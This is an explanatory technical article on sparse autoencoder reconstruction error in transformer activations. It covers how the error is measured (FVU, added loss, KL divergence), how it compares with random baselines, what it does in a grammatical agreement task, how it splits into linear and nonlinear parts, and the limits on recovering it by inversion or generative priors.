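# Recovering what sparse autoencoders miss in transformer activations, by inversion and generative priors

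## What a sparse autoencoder leaves out of an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to interpret the internal states of a language model. As the model processes text, it produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each word or piece of a word. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. An SAE approximates the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and people can often name what a direction represents. For example, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a direction in OpenAI's GPT-4 that becomes active on text about people having flaws. The difference between the activation and the sum is the SAE error.

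The reconstruction error matters because the language model computes with the whole activation, while anyone who works from the SAE sees only its reconstruction. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that even small errors may accumulate until the reconstructed activations no longer reflect what the original model does. Depending on what they already have available, researchers can try to recover the missing part by studying the error vector itself, by working back from an activation to the text that produced it, or by training a second model on typical activations and using it to fill the gap.

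### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each vocabulary entry a probability of coming next. The model first replaces each token with a vector called an embedding, which it looks up in a table that has one vector for each vocabulary entry. For a small model, *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries and embeddings of about 768 numbers.

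The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector they started from. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, Zhang and colleagues write one layer as

new x = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x))

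Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Each token position has its own stream, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. From here on, the activation x is the vector in the stream at one layer and one position. (The word "residual" in the stream's name has nothing to do with the SAE's error.)

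The model's weights and the tokens up to that position completely determine x, so running the same model on the same text gives the same x, apart from rounding differences.

The individual coordinates of x have no natural meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. Neurons inside the layers are not much easier to interpret. Shu and colleagues cite a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions.

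### Encoder, decoder and training loss

The purpose of an SAE is to pull those overlapping directions apart. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list z, the code, in which nearly all entries are zero. Its decoder turns z back into a vector the size of x:

z = σ(Wx + b)

SAE(x) = Dz + c

Training sets the matrices W and D and the constant vectors b and c. Each column of D is a dictionary direction, and the corresponding entry of z, called a latent, gives the amount of that direction in the sum. The function σ determines which latents stay at zero. In the simplest version, σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. According to Zhang and colleagues, z usually has 16 to 128 times as many entries as x. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a large SAE, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4 activations.

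Over a large sample of activations, training makes this quantity as small as it can:

‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared length of the error, and the second is the sum of the latents' sizes, weighted by λ. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, the first term prevents the encoder from producing sparse labels that do not preserve the activation, while the second prevents it from using many small coordinates on every example. The two terms conflict, so a code sparse enough to read comes with some error. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and dictionary size, a sparser code typically means a worse reconstruction.

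The ‖z‖₁ penalty penalizes the size of a latent as well as its presence, so training pushes active latents below their proper values. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK rule, which goes back to Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). TopK keeps the k largest latents, sets the rest to zero, and needs no sparsity penalty.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a different rule, the JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold θ. Values above θ pass through unchanged, and all others become zero. For example, the input to σ for some latent might be 5 when its feature is present and 0.4 when it is absent, because other features overlap with it. A ReLU passes both values, so the latent fires even when its feature is absent. Lowering b by 1 brings the 0.4 to zero but also reduces the 5 to 4. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 returns 5 and 0.

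The JumpReLU's training penalty is λ‖z‖₀, where ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero latents. This count is hard to train on because a tiny shift in the threshold θ almost never changes which latents are active on a given vector, so θ gets no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the gradient of the average loss from the cases that fall in a narrow band around the threshold. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained JumpReLU SAEs on Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, note that TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, whereas a JumpReLU can use more on one token than on another.

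### The error and how to measure it

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) defines the SAE error of an activation x as the vector x − SAE(x), and L0 as the average number of active latents per activation. He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for one small Qwen3 model, with L0 targets of 80 and 160, so well over 99% of the larger dictionary's latents are zero at any token.

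The common measure of the error's size is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = E‖x − SAE(x)‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here E is the average over many activations and x̄ is the mean activation. The denominator is the error from always predicting the mean. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than predicting the mean. Many papers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 − FVU.

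This made-up example has three dimensions and four latents. Let x = (3, 4, 1), and let the dictionary directions be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, b and c are zero, and σ is TopK with k = 1.

- The four dot products are 3, 4, 5 and 1.
- TopK keeps only the 5, so the code is z = (0, 0, 5, 0).
- The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0).
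- The error is (3, 4, 1) − (3, 4, 0) = (0, 0, 1).

If the mean activation is zero, the unexplained fraction of this vector is its squared error divided by its squared length, 1/26, or about 4%. A real FVU averages both quantities over many vectors before dividing. The dictionary contained the missing direction, (0, 0, 1), but the SAE was limited to one latent and left that direction out.

A low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) can hide large errors outside the highest-variance direction, because FVU weights each direction by its variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that in the middle layers of the models they tested, a few extremely large values put 70 to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs that direction accurately gets a low FVU even if it reconstructs the others poorly. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B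 explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, about 890 times the overall FVU. FVU also doesn't measure how much the language model relies on what the SAE misses. Researchers measure that with the added loss, which is the increase in the model's next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

### What "recovering" the error can mean

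Anyone who has the activation x and the SAE can compute the error exactly by subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from x. Recovering the error therefore only makes sense as a goal once we specify what is missing, which may be the activation itself, the text that produced it, or an understanding of the error.

A researcher who has the activation x can compute the SAE's error directly. Explaining what the error consists of requires statistics and better dictionaries, not a model that guesses at missing data, because no data are missing. Engels and colleagues, for example, fitted a linear map from the activation to the error, which splits the error into a linear and a nonlinear part. They then trained new SAEs on each part to see whether it contained features that the first SAE had not learned.

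Someone who has only the code cannot compute the error, because there is no x to subtract the reconstruction from. This happens when nobody stored the activations, or when a researcher has edited the code, say by halving one latent, and wants to know what a realistic activation with the new code would look like. The code does not determine x. In the toy case, (3, 4, 1), (3, 4, −2), (4, 3.25, 1) and infinitely many other vectors all produce the code (0, 0, 5, 0). The decoder returns (3, 4, 0) for every one of them, but each has a different error. For an edited code, one could add the old error to the new reconstruction. This takes little computation, but it assumes that the edit would not have changed the rest of the activation, which may well be false if the left-out part normally varies with the latent.

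Choosing among the candidates takes a generative prior, a model of what is likely, learned from many examples. A clerk faces a similar problem when water has blurred the age on a census form but the rest legibly describes a widow with a pension and two grandchildren. A clerk who has seen thousands of other forms would guess an age between sixty and ninety and would usually be right, but occasionally the woman is 52 and nothing on the form shows it. With activations, the legible part is the code, and the other forms are activations collected from ordinary text. If nearly all of those with a code like the toy one had a third coordinate near 1, the prior would assign a higher probability to (3, 4, 1) than to (3, 4, −2). The completed vector would be plausible, but the prior cannot establish whether it is faithful, meaning true of this particular activation.

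*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) presents such a prior, a diffusion model trained on activations. Diffusion models, like the related flow-matching models, learn to turn random noise into realistic examples step by step. The paper proposes its model for tasks such as steering, where a researcher pushes an activation in some direction and wants it to remain realistic. Completing an SAE code is harder in one respect, because the result must also agree with the code.

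The remaining task is inversion, which means recovering the text that produced x. How far this can succeed depends on what counts as an inverse. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that a transformer is not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because some of its components send different vectors to the same result. If arbitrary inputs are allowed, a search may find one that gives nearly the right output but bears no resemblance to the original. When inputs must be language, the paper counts all language models as invertible, by which it essentially means that someone can find an inverting function in practice. The title of *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) states the claim outright. A function is injective if no two inputs share an output, which guarantees a unique answer but does not by itself make that answer easy to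 find.

Inversion may also help someone who has only a code. Only some of the vectors that fit the code arise from text, so a search over texts has fewer candidates than a search over vectors.

### Copying and explaining

If an inversion method recovers the prompt exactly, rerunning the model on that prompt reproduces x with an FVU of zero. This is a valuable check on the inversion, but it doesn't explain the SAE's error, because the method took x as input and the rerun only returns it. In the toy case, the researcher still doesn't know what (0, 0, 1) stands for. The prompt produces the whole activation, including the part the SAE captured, so recovering it doesn't show which words produced the leftover or what later layers do with it.

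An autoencoder can reconstruct activations perfectly and still be useless. For example, one could define an "autoencoder" that outputs SAE(x) plus the error. Gao and colleagues give a less obvious case. An infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate dictionary entry for each possible vector, but it would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that a low training loss does not imply interpretability.

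An explanation has to be simpler than the vector it explains, and it has to make predictions about other vectors. "The third coordinate of the error tracks the token's position in the sentence" is an explanation, though it may be a bad one. It predicts the error on untested texts, and a few dozen of them could refute it. A copy of x makes no such prediction. The recovered prompt does, however, allow an explanation to be tested by changing one word, rerunning the model, and checking whether the error changes.

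## Measure the error and its effect on the model

Before explaining an SAE's error, a researcher needs to know how large it is and how much the language model's predictions depend on it. The researcher can measure the size by comparing the activation with its reconstruction, but measuring the effect requires running the model again with the reconstruction in place of the activation.

### Size and direction

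The first step is to collect activations from text that played no part in the SAE's training, pass each one through the SAE, and compute the FVU. Many papers also report the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction:

cos(x, SAE(x)) = x · SAE(x) / (‖x‖ ‖SAE(x)‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the earlier toy case, with x = (3, 4, 1) and the reconstruction (3, 4, 0), it is 25 / (√26 × 5), or about 0.98.

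Cosine similarity ignores length. A reconstruction that is half of x has a cosine similarity of 1 with x, yet its squared error is a quarter of the squared length of x. The cosine does set a lower bound on the error, though. If it equals c, even the best rescaling of the reconstruction leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the squared length unexplained. In the toy case that fraction is 1/26, the same 4% as before. A cosine of 0.9 leaves at least 19% unexplained.

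Unlike FVU, the usual cosine also doesn't subtract the mean activation, so any large component that all activations share raises every SAE's score. Delisle and Tan cite an older finding that a few outlier dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between a language model's word vectors.

### Added loss and KL divergence

Measuring the error's effect on the model takes two runs on the same text. In the first, the researcher runs the unchanged model and records the probabilities p that it assigns to the next token at each position. In the second, the researcher replaces x with SAE(x) at every position in one layer, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and records the new probabilities q. A quick way to test the code is a third run that replaces x with SAE(x) plus the error, which should give p again, apart from rounding.

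The added loss, which Delisle and Tan call the splice cost, is the average over positions of

ln p(t) − ln q(t)

where t is the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over every vocabulary entry v. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, p is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and q is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). If the first token comes next, the added loss at that position is zero, because that token's probability doesn't change. But the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of the other two tokens, so the KL divergence is 0.4 ln 4 − 0.1 ln 4, or about 0.42 nats.

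If next tokens in the text occurred exactly as often as p predicts, the average added loss would equal the average KL divergence. Real text departs from the model's predictions, so the two measures differ. The added loss at a single position is negative when the reconstruction raises the probability of the correct next token, but the KL divergence is never negative.

There is some disagreement about whether KL divergence or added loss matters more. KL divergence is the stricter test of whether a reconstruction can replace the activation, but some of the differences it measures may be noise in the original predictions that no one needs to explain. Added loss largely excludes that noise. Reporting both takes almost no extra work, since they come from the same two runs.

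### Why "percent of loss recovered" flatters an SAE

Papers often convert the added loss into a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the intact model, and L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. L_ablated is the loss after a much cruder intervention, commonly zero ablation, which replaces the activation with a vector of zeros. In the residual stream, zero ablation deletes everything the model has computed about the token so far.

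Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.5 nats and zero ablation raises it to 12.5. One SAE brings the loss to 3.0 and another to 2.6. They recover 95% and 99% of the loss, but the first adds five times as much loss as the second. An added loss of 0.5 nats means that the probability of the correct token typically falls to about 61% of its former value. Zero ablation is such a poor baseline that almost any SAE scores well against it. In this example, the ablated model does worse than guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.8 nats.

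The same SAE gets a different score with a milder baseline. If replacing each activation with the mean activation gave a loss of 7.5, the first SAE would recover 90%.

Scores near 100% also hide differences between SAEs. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), loss recovered stays between 0.982 and 0.997 for a group of SAEs whose training budgets differ by a factor of 100. If the ablated loss were 10 nats above the original, those two scores would mean added losses of 0.18 and 0.03 nats, a sixfold difference. Readers can convert scores this way only if the paper gives the original and ablated losses.

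### Gurnee's comparison with random errors

An added loss of 0.2 nats could mean that the SAE misses something important, or that any equally large error in the activation would raise the loss about as much. In 2024 Wes Gurnee tried to distinguish these explanations on GPT-2 small, using publicly available residual stream SAEs with dictionaries 32 times as wide as the activation. For each activation x, he measured the distance to SAE(x), then replaced x with a random vector the same distance away.

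Over about 2 million tokens, the SAE reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors, depending on the layer, and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much. Gurnee called the SAE errors "pathological" because they seemed to do more harm than random errors of the same size.

He ruled out several simple explanations:

- **Length.** SAE reconstructions tend to be too short. Rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length caused almost no KL divergence, so the harm came from the direction of the error.
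- **Angle.** Random vectors with the same cosine similarity to x as the reconstruction did about as little harm as those at the same distance.
- **Accumulation over positions.** SAE errors at neighboring tokens might reinforce each other where random errors cancel. Gurnee replaced a single token's activation, and the SAE's KL divergence at that token was still more than twice the random one.

Individual tokens varied widely around these averages. When he drew 500 random vectors for each of several tokens, many SAE reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random vector, and others did far more. He found no obvious pattern in which tokens had the more harmful reconstructions. The gap between SAE reconstructions and random vectors was smaller for SAEs on attention block outputs. All of these SAEs were for GPT-2 small, and he warned that other models might behave differently.

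### The choice of random baseline

Gurnee's random vectors were isotropic, meaning every direction was equally likely. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others. Gurnee had already raised this as a possible problem, as Lee and Heimersheim (2024) acknowledge in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*.

Suppose, for example, that activations have 768 dimensions but vary along only 200 of them, and later layers ignore the other 568. Only about 200/768, or 26%, of an isotropic error's squared length could affect later layers, compared with all of it for an SAE error that lies within the 200 directions. For very small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error's length, so the SAE error would cause about 3.8 times as much KL divergence as an isotropic error of the same length. That is within Gurnee's range, even though the SAE error in this example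 is typical of errors within the 200 directions.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found evidence for this kind of effect. When they perturbed activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small, the model was much less sensitive to isotropic directions than to random directions with the mean and covariance of real activations. They therefore judged isotropic directions a poor baseline. They didn't test SAE reconstructions.

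They also found that small changes to an activation hardly affect the output. When they rotated a real activation toward a random direction, the KL divergence stayed low until about 40 degrees and then rose. Because of this initial plateau, halving an SAE's error may remove nearly all of its effect on the output, or very little, depending on how large the error was to begin with.

Their baseline had a flaw of its own. To get a direction they subtracted the original activation x from some other activation y. Moving a fraction s of the way along it gives

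x + s(y − x) = (1 − s)x + sy

so the push erases part of x as well as adding something new. An SAE error need not do that. Lee and Heimersheim instead took two unrelated activations, y₁ and y₂, and pushed along their difference, which leaves x whole. They tried this with real activations and with random vectors that had a matching mean and covariance, and found little difference between the two. The directions that subtracted x changed the output more than either. Heimersheim and Mendel later added a note to their post saying that this flaw might largely explain one of their own results, that pushes toward real activations have more effect than pushes toward covariance-matched random ones.

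Most of the excess KL divergence that Gurnee found disappeared with the new baseline. Lee and Heimersheim first reproduced his result against isotropic vectors on about 2 million tokens. They then replaced those vectors with errors of the same size along the difference between two activations, and the average KL divergence came much closer to the SAE's. At layer 6, the two were nearly equal for SAEs with a range of L0 values.

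Engels and colleagues slightly overstate these replies when they say that the effect disappears. In Lee's forum version of the study (2024), the SAE's KL divergence is above the new baseline at some layers and below it at others, and Lee lists the variation as an open question. The comparison also uses means, from which we can learn little about the very bad reconstructions that Gurnee saw at individual tokens.

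Whether the SAE's error seems unusually harmful depends on the baseline. The error does more damage than isotropic noise, which has no preferred direction, but on average it does no more than the ordinary variation between two activations. The second comparison removes the evidence that SAEs err in unusually harmful directions. It doesn't show that the errors are harmless, since the difference between two real activations contains much information that the model uses. An SAE that simply missed some ordinary features would produce errors of about this kind.

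A reconstruction can have a large error and still give a low KL divergence. End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output, so their reconstructions can lie far from x. When Lee and Heimersheim extended the errors of such SAEs at layer 6, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50, more than half the average distance between two activations there (about 82), and then rose steeply. Lee suspects that end-to-end SAEs keep the KL divergence low by using parts of the space where activations seldom lie. If so, someone who checks only the output measures could accept a reconstruction that no text would produce.

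### What the error contributes to one task

Averages over ordinary text don't show which computation the error disrupts. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, by Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues, examines a single grammatical task in Gemma-2 2B. It uses SAEs from Gemma Scope, an open collection that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained on every layer of that model.

The prompts were phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", after which the verb must agree with "girls". Their measure m was the score the model gives the correct verb form minus the score it gives the wrong one. They treated the SAE error at each layer as one more component next to the latents, and asked what happened when they replaced it with its average over all prompts. To compare runs, they used a quantity called faithfulness:

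F = (m_altered − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

Here m_full comes from the intact model and m_empty from a run with every component set to its average value. A score of 1 means the altered model does as well as the intact one, and 0 means it does no better than the run with average values.

Faithfulness has the same form as loss recovered, and it too can be distorted by a small denominator. When the model barely prefers either verb, the denominator is close to zero and F can take extreme values. The researchers therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model strongly preferred the correct verb. For one set of about 1,000 components, this filtering lowered the average score from 0.83 to 0.53.

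Replacing the errors with their averages at the last token, in every layer but the final two, reduced faithfulness to 0.13. With the errors still averaged, the researchers then restored selected latents to their values in the intact model. Restoring only the most important latent at layer 18, which responds to plural subjects, had no effect. Restoring the top 25 there raised faithfulness to about 0.6, and adding the top 25 at layer 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. Restoring three latents in each of layers 16 to 21 was enough to recover faithfulness fully.

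Much of the error's importance therefore seems to lie in helping later layers compute a few dozen latents that the SAEs do capture. Consistent with this, when the researchers averaged the errors in four consecutive layers at a time, doing so in layers 14 to 17 caused the most damage, while doing so in groups starting at layer 18 or later had little effect. But other parts of the model may compensate for missing components, so a small effect doesn't prove that an error is unimportant.

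Kutsyk and colleagues favor an explanation called cross-layer superposition, in which the model builds up a feature over several layers and each layer's SAE fails to capture the unfinished versions. The errors may also contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed. They find this less natural, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss the same features, but their experiments don't exclude it.

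Alternatively, removing the error may push the activation outside the range that later layers normally receive, so that they fail regardless of what the error contained. Putting the error back would then help only by returning the activation to its normal range. The restoration results also fit this explanation, since setting the important latents by hand would repair the damage either way.

The researchers also swapped errors between prompts with singular and plural subjects. For the important layers, this moved the model toward the verb form that suited the prompt the error came from. An error from another prompt should be as normal as the one it replaces, so a return to the normal range doesn't explain this consistent push. The errors must carry some information about the subject. It is still unclear how much of the fall to 0.13 comes from losing that information and how much comes from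 an abnormal input. A sensible next experiment would be to restore the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately.

The same post includes a caution about measuring information in the error with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a vector. At first, Hua's probes on the SAE error were more accurate than his probes on the full activation. When he fitted them by logistic regression instead, accuracy rose for both and the probes on the full activation did better, so the error's apparent advantage probably came from the original training settings.

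### Current figures for open SAEs

These figures come from papers of 2026.

| SAE | Language model and layer | L0 | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | Gemma-2-2B, layers 6, 12 and 22 | 72–82 | FVU about 0.19 to 0.25 |
| Gemma Scope, 64,000 latents | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 74 | FVU about 0.18 |
| TopK SAE from Delisle and Tan | GPT-2, middle layer | 64 | FVU 0.004, or 0.14 without the highest-variance direction |
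| TopK SAE from Delisle and Tan | Qwen-2.5-7B, middle layer | 64 | FVU 0.0004, or 0.33 without the highest-variance direction |
| SAEs in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* | not comparable with the rows above | 977–1,987 | loss recovered 0.982 to 0.997 |

The Gemma Scope figures, also from Delisle and Tan, suggest that a good open SAE with 70 to 80 active latents still misses around a fifth of the variance, and that quadrupling the dictionary at layer 12 reduces the missing share only from about 21% to 18%. Judged by FVU alone, the Qwen SAE looks about 500 times better than Gemma Scope at layer 12, mostly because of Qwen's one dominant direction. The excellent figures in the last row are not directly comparable with the rest, because those SAEs use more than ten times as many latents per token and were scored on a different measure.

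Two figures are comparable only if they come from the same model, layer and place within the layer, with the same L0 and preferably the same dictionary size. The name of an SAE collection isn't enough to identify these settings. For example, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for five sizes of Gemma 3, at three places in each layer, with dictionaries from about 16,000 to 1 million latents and L0 targets from 10 to 150. Raw squared error isn't useful for comparing layers, because the lengths of their activations can differ by several orders of magnitude. FVU at least removes that difference in scale.

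The formula also needs checking. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) defines FVU as the variance of the error divided by the variance of x. Variance ignores a constant offset, so a reconstruction that is wrong by the same vector every time has a perfect FVU of 0. The formula used so far has the average squared error in the numerator, so it counts that offset in full.

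An SAE's measured error also depends on the text that supplies the activations. The domain-specific SAEs in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs at the same L0, for two sizes of Gemma 2. An SAE trained on short passages can also look better or worse when tested on long ones. Whether the test includes the first token matters too. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that leaving it out reduced the share of variance along the dominant direction from 97% to 3%.

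Comparisons of added loss or KL divergence require the same text, positions and number of inserted SAEs, since errors compound when activations are replaced at several layers. The SAEs must also have the same training objective. McDougall and colleagues fine-tune some SAEs on a mixture of squared error and KL divergence, which trains them directly on one of the measures being compared. Comparisons of the percentage of loss recovered also require the same ablation baseline.

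Running every SAE through the same code is the easiest way to meet these conditions. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides such code, including tests of how useful the latents are, and results for more than 200 SAEs. According to Delisle and Tan, the benchmark shows that a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy doesn't reliably improve scores on those tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more extreme case, using artificial data for which the researchers knew every true feature. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered 9% of the features.

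## Split the error and recover the simple parts

As dictionaries grow, the SAE error shrinks more slowly. Gao and colleagues found that a power law plus a constant fits this trend best, which suggests that some error would remain at any dictionary size. Researchers call the unexplained part of the activation "dark matter", although *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that papers use the term for several quantities. Engels and colleagues measured how much of the SAE error a linear function of the activation can predict, to learn what the error consists of.

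### Predict the error from the activation

They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and dropped the first 200 positions of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more accurately. This left about 247,000 activations, 150,000 for fitting each regression and 97,000 for testing it. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and from Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B.

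One regression predicts the squared length of the error, which is a single number:

‖x − SAE(x)‖² ≈ a · x + constant

The other predicts the whole error vector:

x − SAE(x) ≈ Bx + constant

Least squares determines the vector a, the square matrix B and the constants. The score is R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains on the test activations. For the error vector, R² is an average over the coordinates.

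The full activation predicts the length of the error well. The paper reports an R² of 70% to 95% for every combination of model, layer, dictionary size and L0, though its layer-by-layer results are lower in the first few layers and drop steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the number of active latents, the length of x and the model's loss, do much worse, except in the first few layers, where the token's identity predicts the length best.

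The error vector is harder to predict. R² ranges from 15% to 72%, and it falls as the dictionary grows or L0 rises. B must be doing more than correcting the length of the reconstructions, which in Gemma Scope are about 10% shorter than the activations. If it corrected only length, the predicted error would point along x, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the actual cosine similarity is about 0.5.

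### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and the rest of the SAE error the nonlinear error. To measure the rest, they add the predicted error to the reconstruction and compute how much of the activation's variance is still unexplained:

FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, SAE(x) + Bx)

The nonlinear FVU is roughly the ordinary FVU multiplied by the share of the error that B fails to predict. If an SAE has an FVU of 0.20 and B predicts half of its error, the nonlinear FVU is 0.10. A larger SAE with an FVU of 0.15 would have the same nonlinear FVU if B predicted only a third of its error.

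Those numbers are made up, but they follow the pattern the researchers found in the middle layers of both Gemma models. At a fixed L0, larger dictionaries had less linear error and about the same nonlinear error. In other layers the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with dictionary size, though there were few SAEs to compare. If the middle-layer trend continued, adding latents without raising L0 would never remove the nonlinear error. The curve they fitted to the total error also levels off above the nonlinear FVU, so some linear error would remain too. Both conclusions are extrapolations from the dictionaries available at the time.

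The same pattern holds for individual tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error at each token by a single constant predicts a larger SAE's error there well, so the two SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens. A researcher can therefore use a small SAE to find many of these tokens before training a large one. As dictionaries grow, the linear error at each token shrinks while the nonlinear error stays about the same.

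"Nonlinear" here means only that the regression failed to predict this part of the error. That failure doesn't establish that the language model stores some features nonlinearly, and the SAE's own mistakes would also end up in this part.

### Whether the two parts really differ

A regression will split any error into two parts, so the split is only interesting if the parts behave differently. Engels and colleagues first applied the earlier length test to each part.

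The test relies on the fact that a linear function can predict the squared length of a sum of sparse, nearly perpendicular features. Suppose one feature adds (3, 0) when it is present and another adds (0, 4). With a = (3, 4), the product a · x is 9 for (3, 0), 16 for (0, 4) and 25 for (3, 4), which is the squared length in each case. If the features overlap or vary in strength, the prediction is only approximate. Across 329 SAEs, the test predicted the squared length of x almost perfectly and that of the linear error well. It did notably worse on the nonlinear error, which suggests that this part contains fewer features that lack a latent. The comparison may slightly favor the linear error, because the regression had already assigned to it whatever x predicts best.

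They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The linear and nonlinear parts are about equally large. After about 100 million training tokens, the SAE for the linear error had an FVU of about 0.54, and the SAE for the nonlinear error had an FVU of about 0.59. To compare interpretability, they had Llama 3.1 70B explain each latent, then predict where it would fire from that explanation alone. Latents from the linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher.

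These differences are real but small. A sparse dictionary explained about 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error and 46% in the linear error, so the nonlinear error must also contain a good deal of sparse structure. The result also comes from a single original SAE.

Finally, the researchers put SAE(x) plus one part of the error back into the model. Each part removed some of the added loss, roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have removed slightly more than its share. The language model evidently uses both parts, so the nonlinear error can't be dismissed as noise.

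### A proposed account of the parts

Engels and colleagues suggest that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component, meaning one that no small set of directions can represent. The SAE error would then have these ingredients:

error = dense component + features missing from the dictionary + mistakes about features in the dictionary

They propose that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error mostly of the SAE's mistakes.

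They checked this with artificial data whose components were known. They treated SAE reconstructions as if they were activations and hid part of the dictionary to create missing features. They then added random noise to the artificial activations to represent the dense component, and to the SAE's output to represent its mistakes. The estimated size of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise in the activations, and the estimated size of the mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the output. The cross-correlations were only 0.14 and 0.10. But the method did not work as expected when they built the artificial activations from random directions instead of an SAE's dictionary.

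The check shows that the regression can separate these parts under favorable conditions, but a real encoder's errors are unlikely to look like independent noise. If the encoder overlooks one feature whenever another is strong, its errors depend on x, and a linear map may predict some of them. The researchers acknowledge that their method would then overestimate the dense component. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* therefore treats the dense component as a proposed explanation, and nobody has yet identified it in a trained model's activations.

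### Predictable from the activation does not mean predictable from the code

About half the error is linearly predictable, but the regression needs x as its input, so someone who has only the code can't run it.

Suppose each activation is a multiple of (0.6, 0.8, 0) plus a third coordinate, and the SAE's dictionary has no direction for that coordinate. The activations (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, −2) then have errors (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −2). The matrix B that keeps the third coordinate and sets the others to zero predicts every error from the activation with an R² of 1. But both activations have the same code, and if the third coordinate is independent of the other two, no function of the code can predict it better than its average does.

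The following identity separates what the code can recover from what it can't. Let E[x|z] be the average of all activations with the code z. Since SAE(x) depends only on z,

E‖x − SAE(x)‖² = E‖x − E[x|z]‖² + E‖E[x|z] − SAE(x)‖²

The first term on the right is the spread among activations that share a code, and no decoder can remove it. The second is how much the best possible decoder would improve on the SAE's own. Using a prior to complete an activation from its code can't bring the average squared error below the first term either. Linear error can belong to either term, so its size doesn't indicate how much of the error a decoder could recover from the code.

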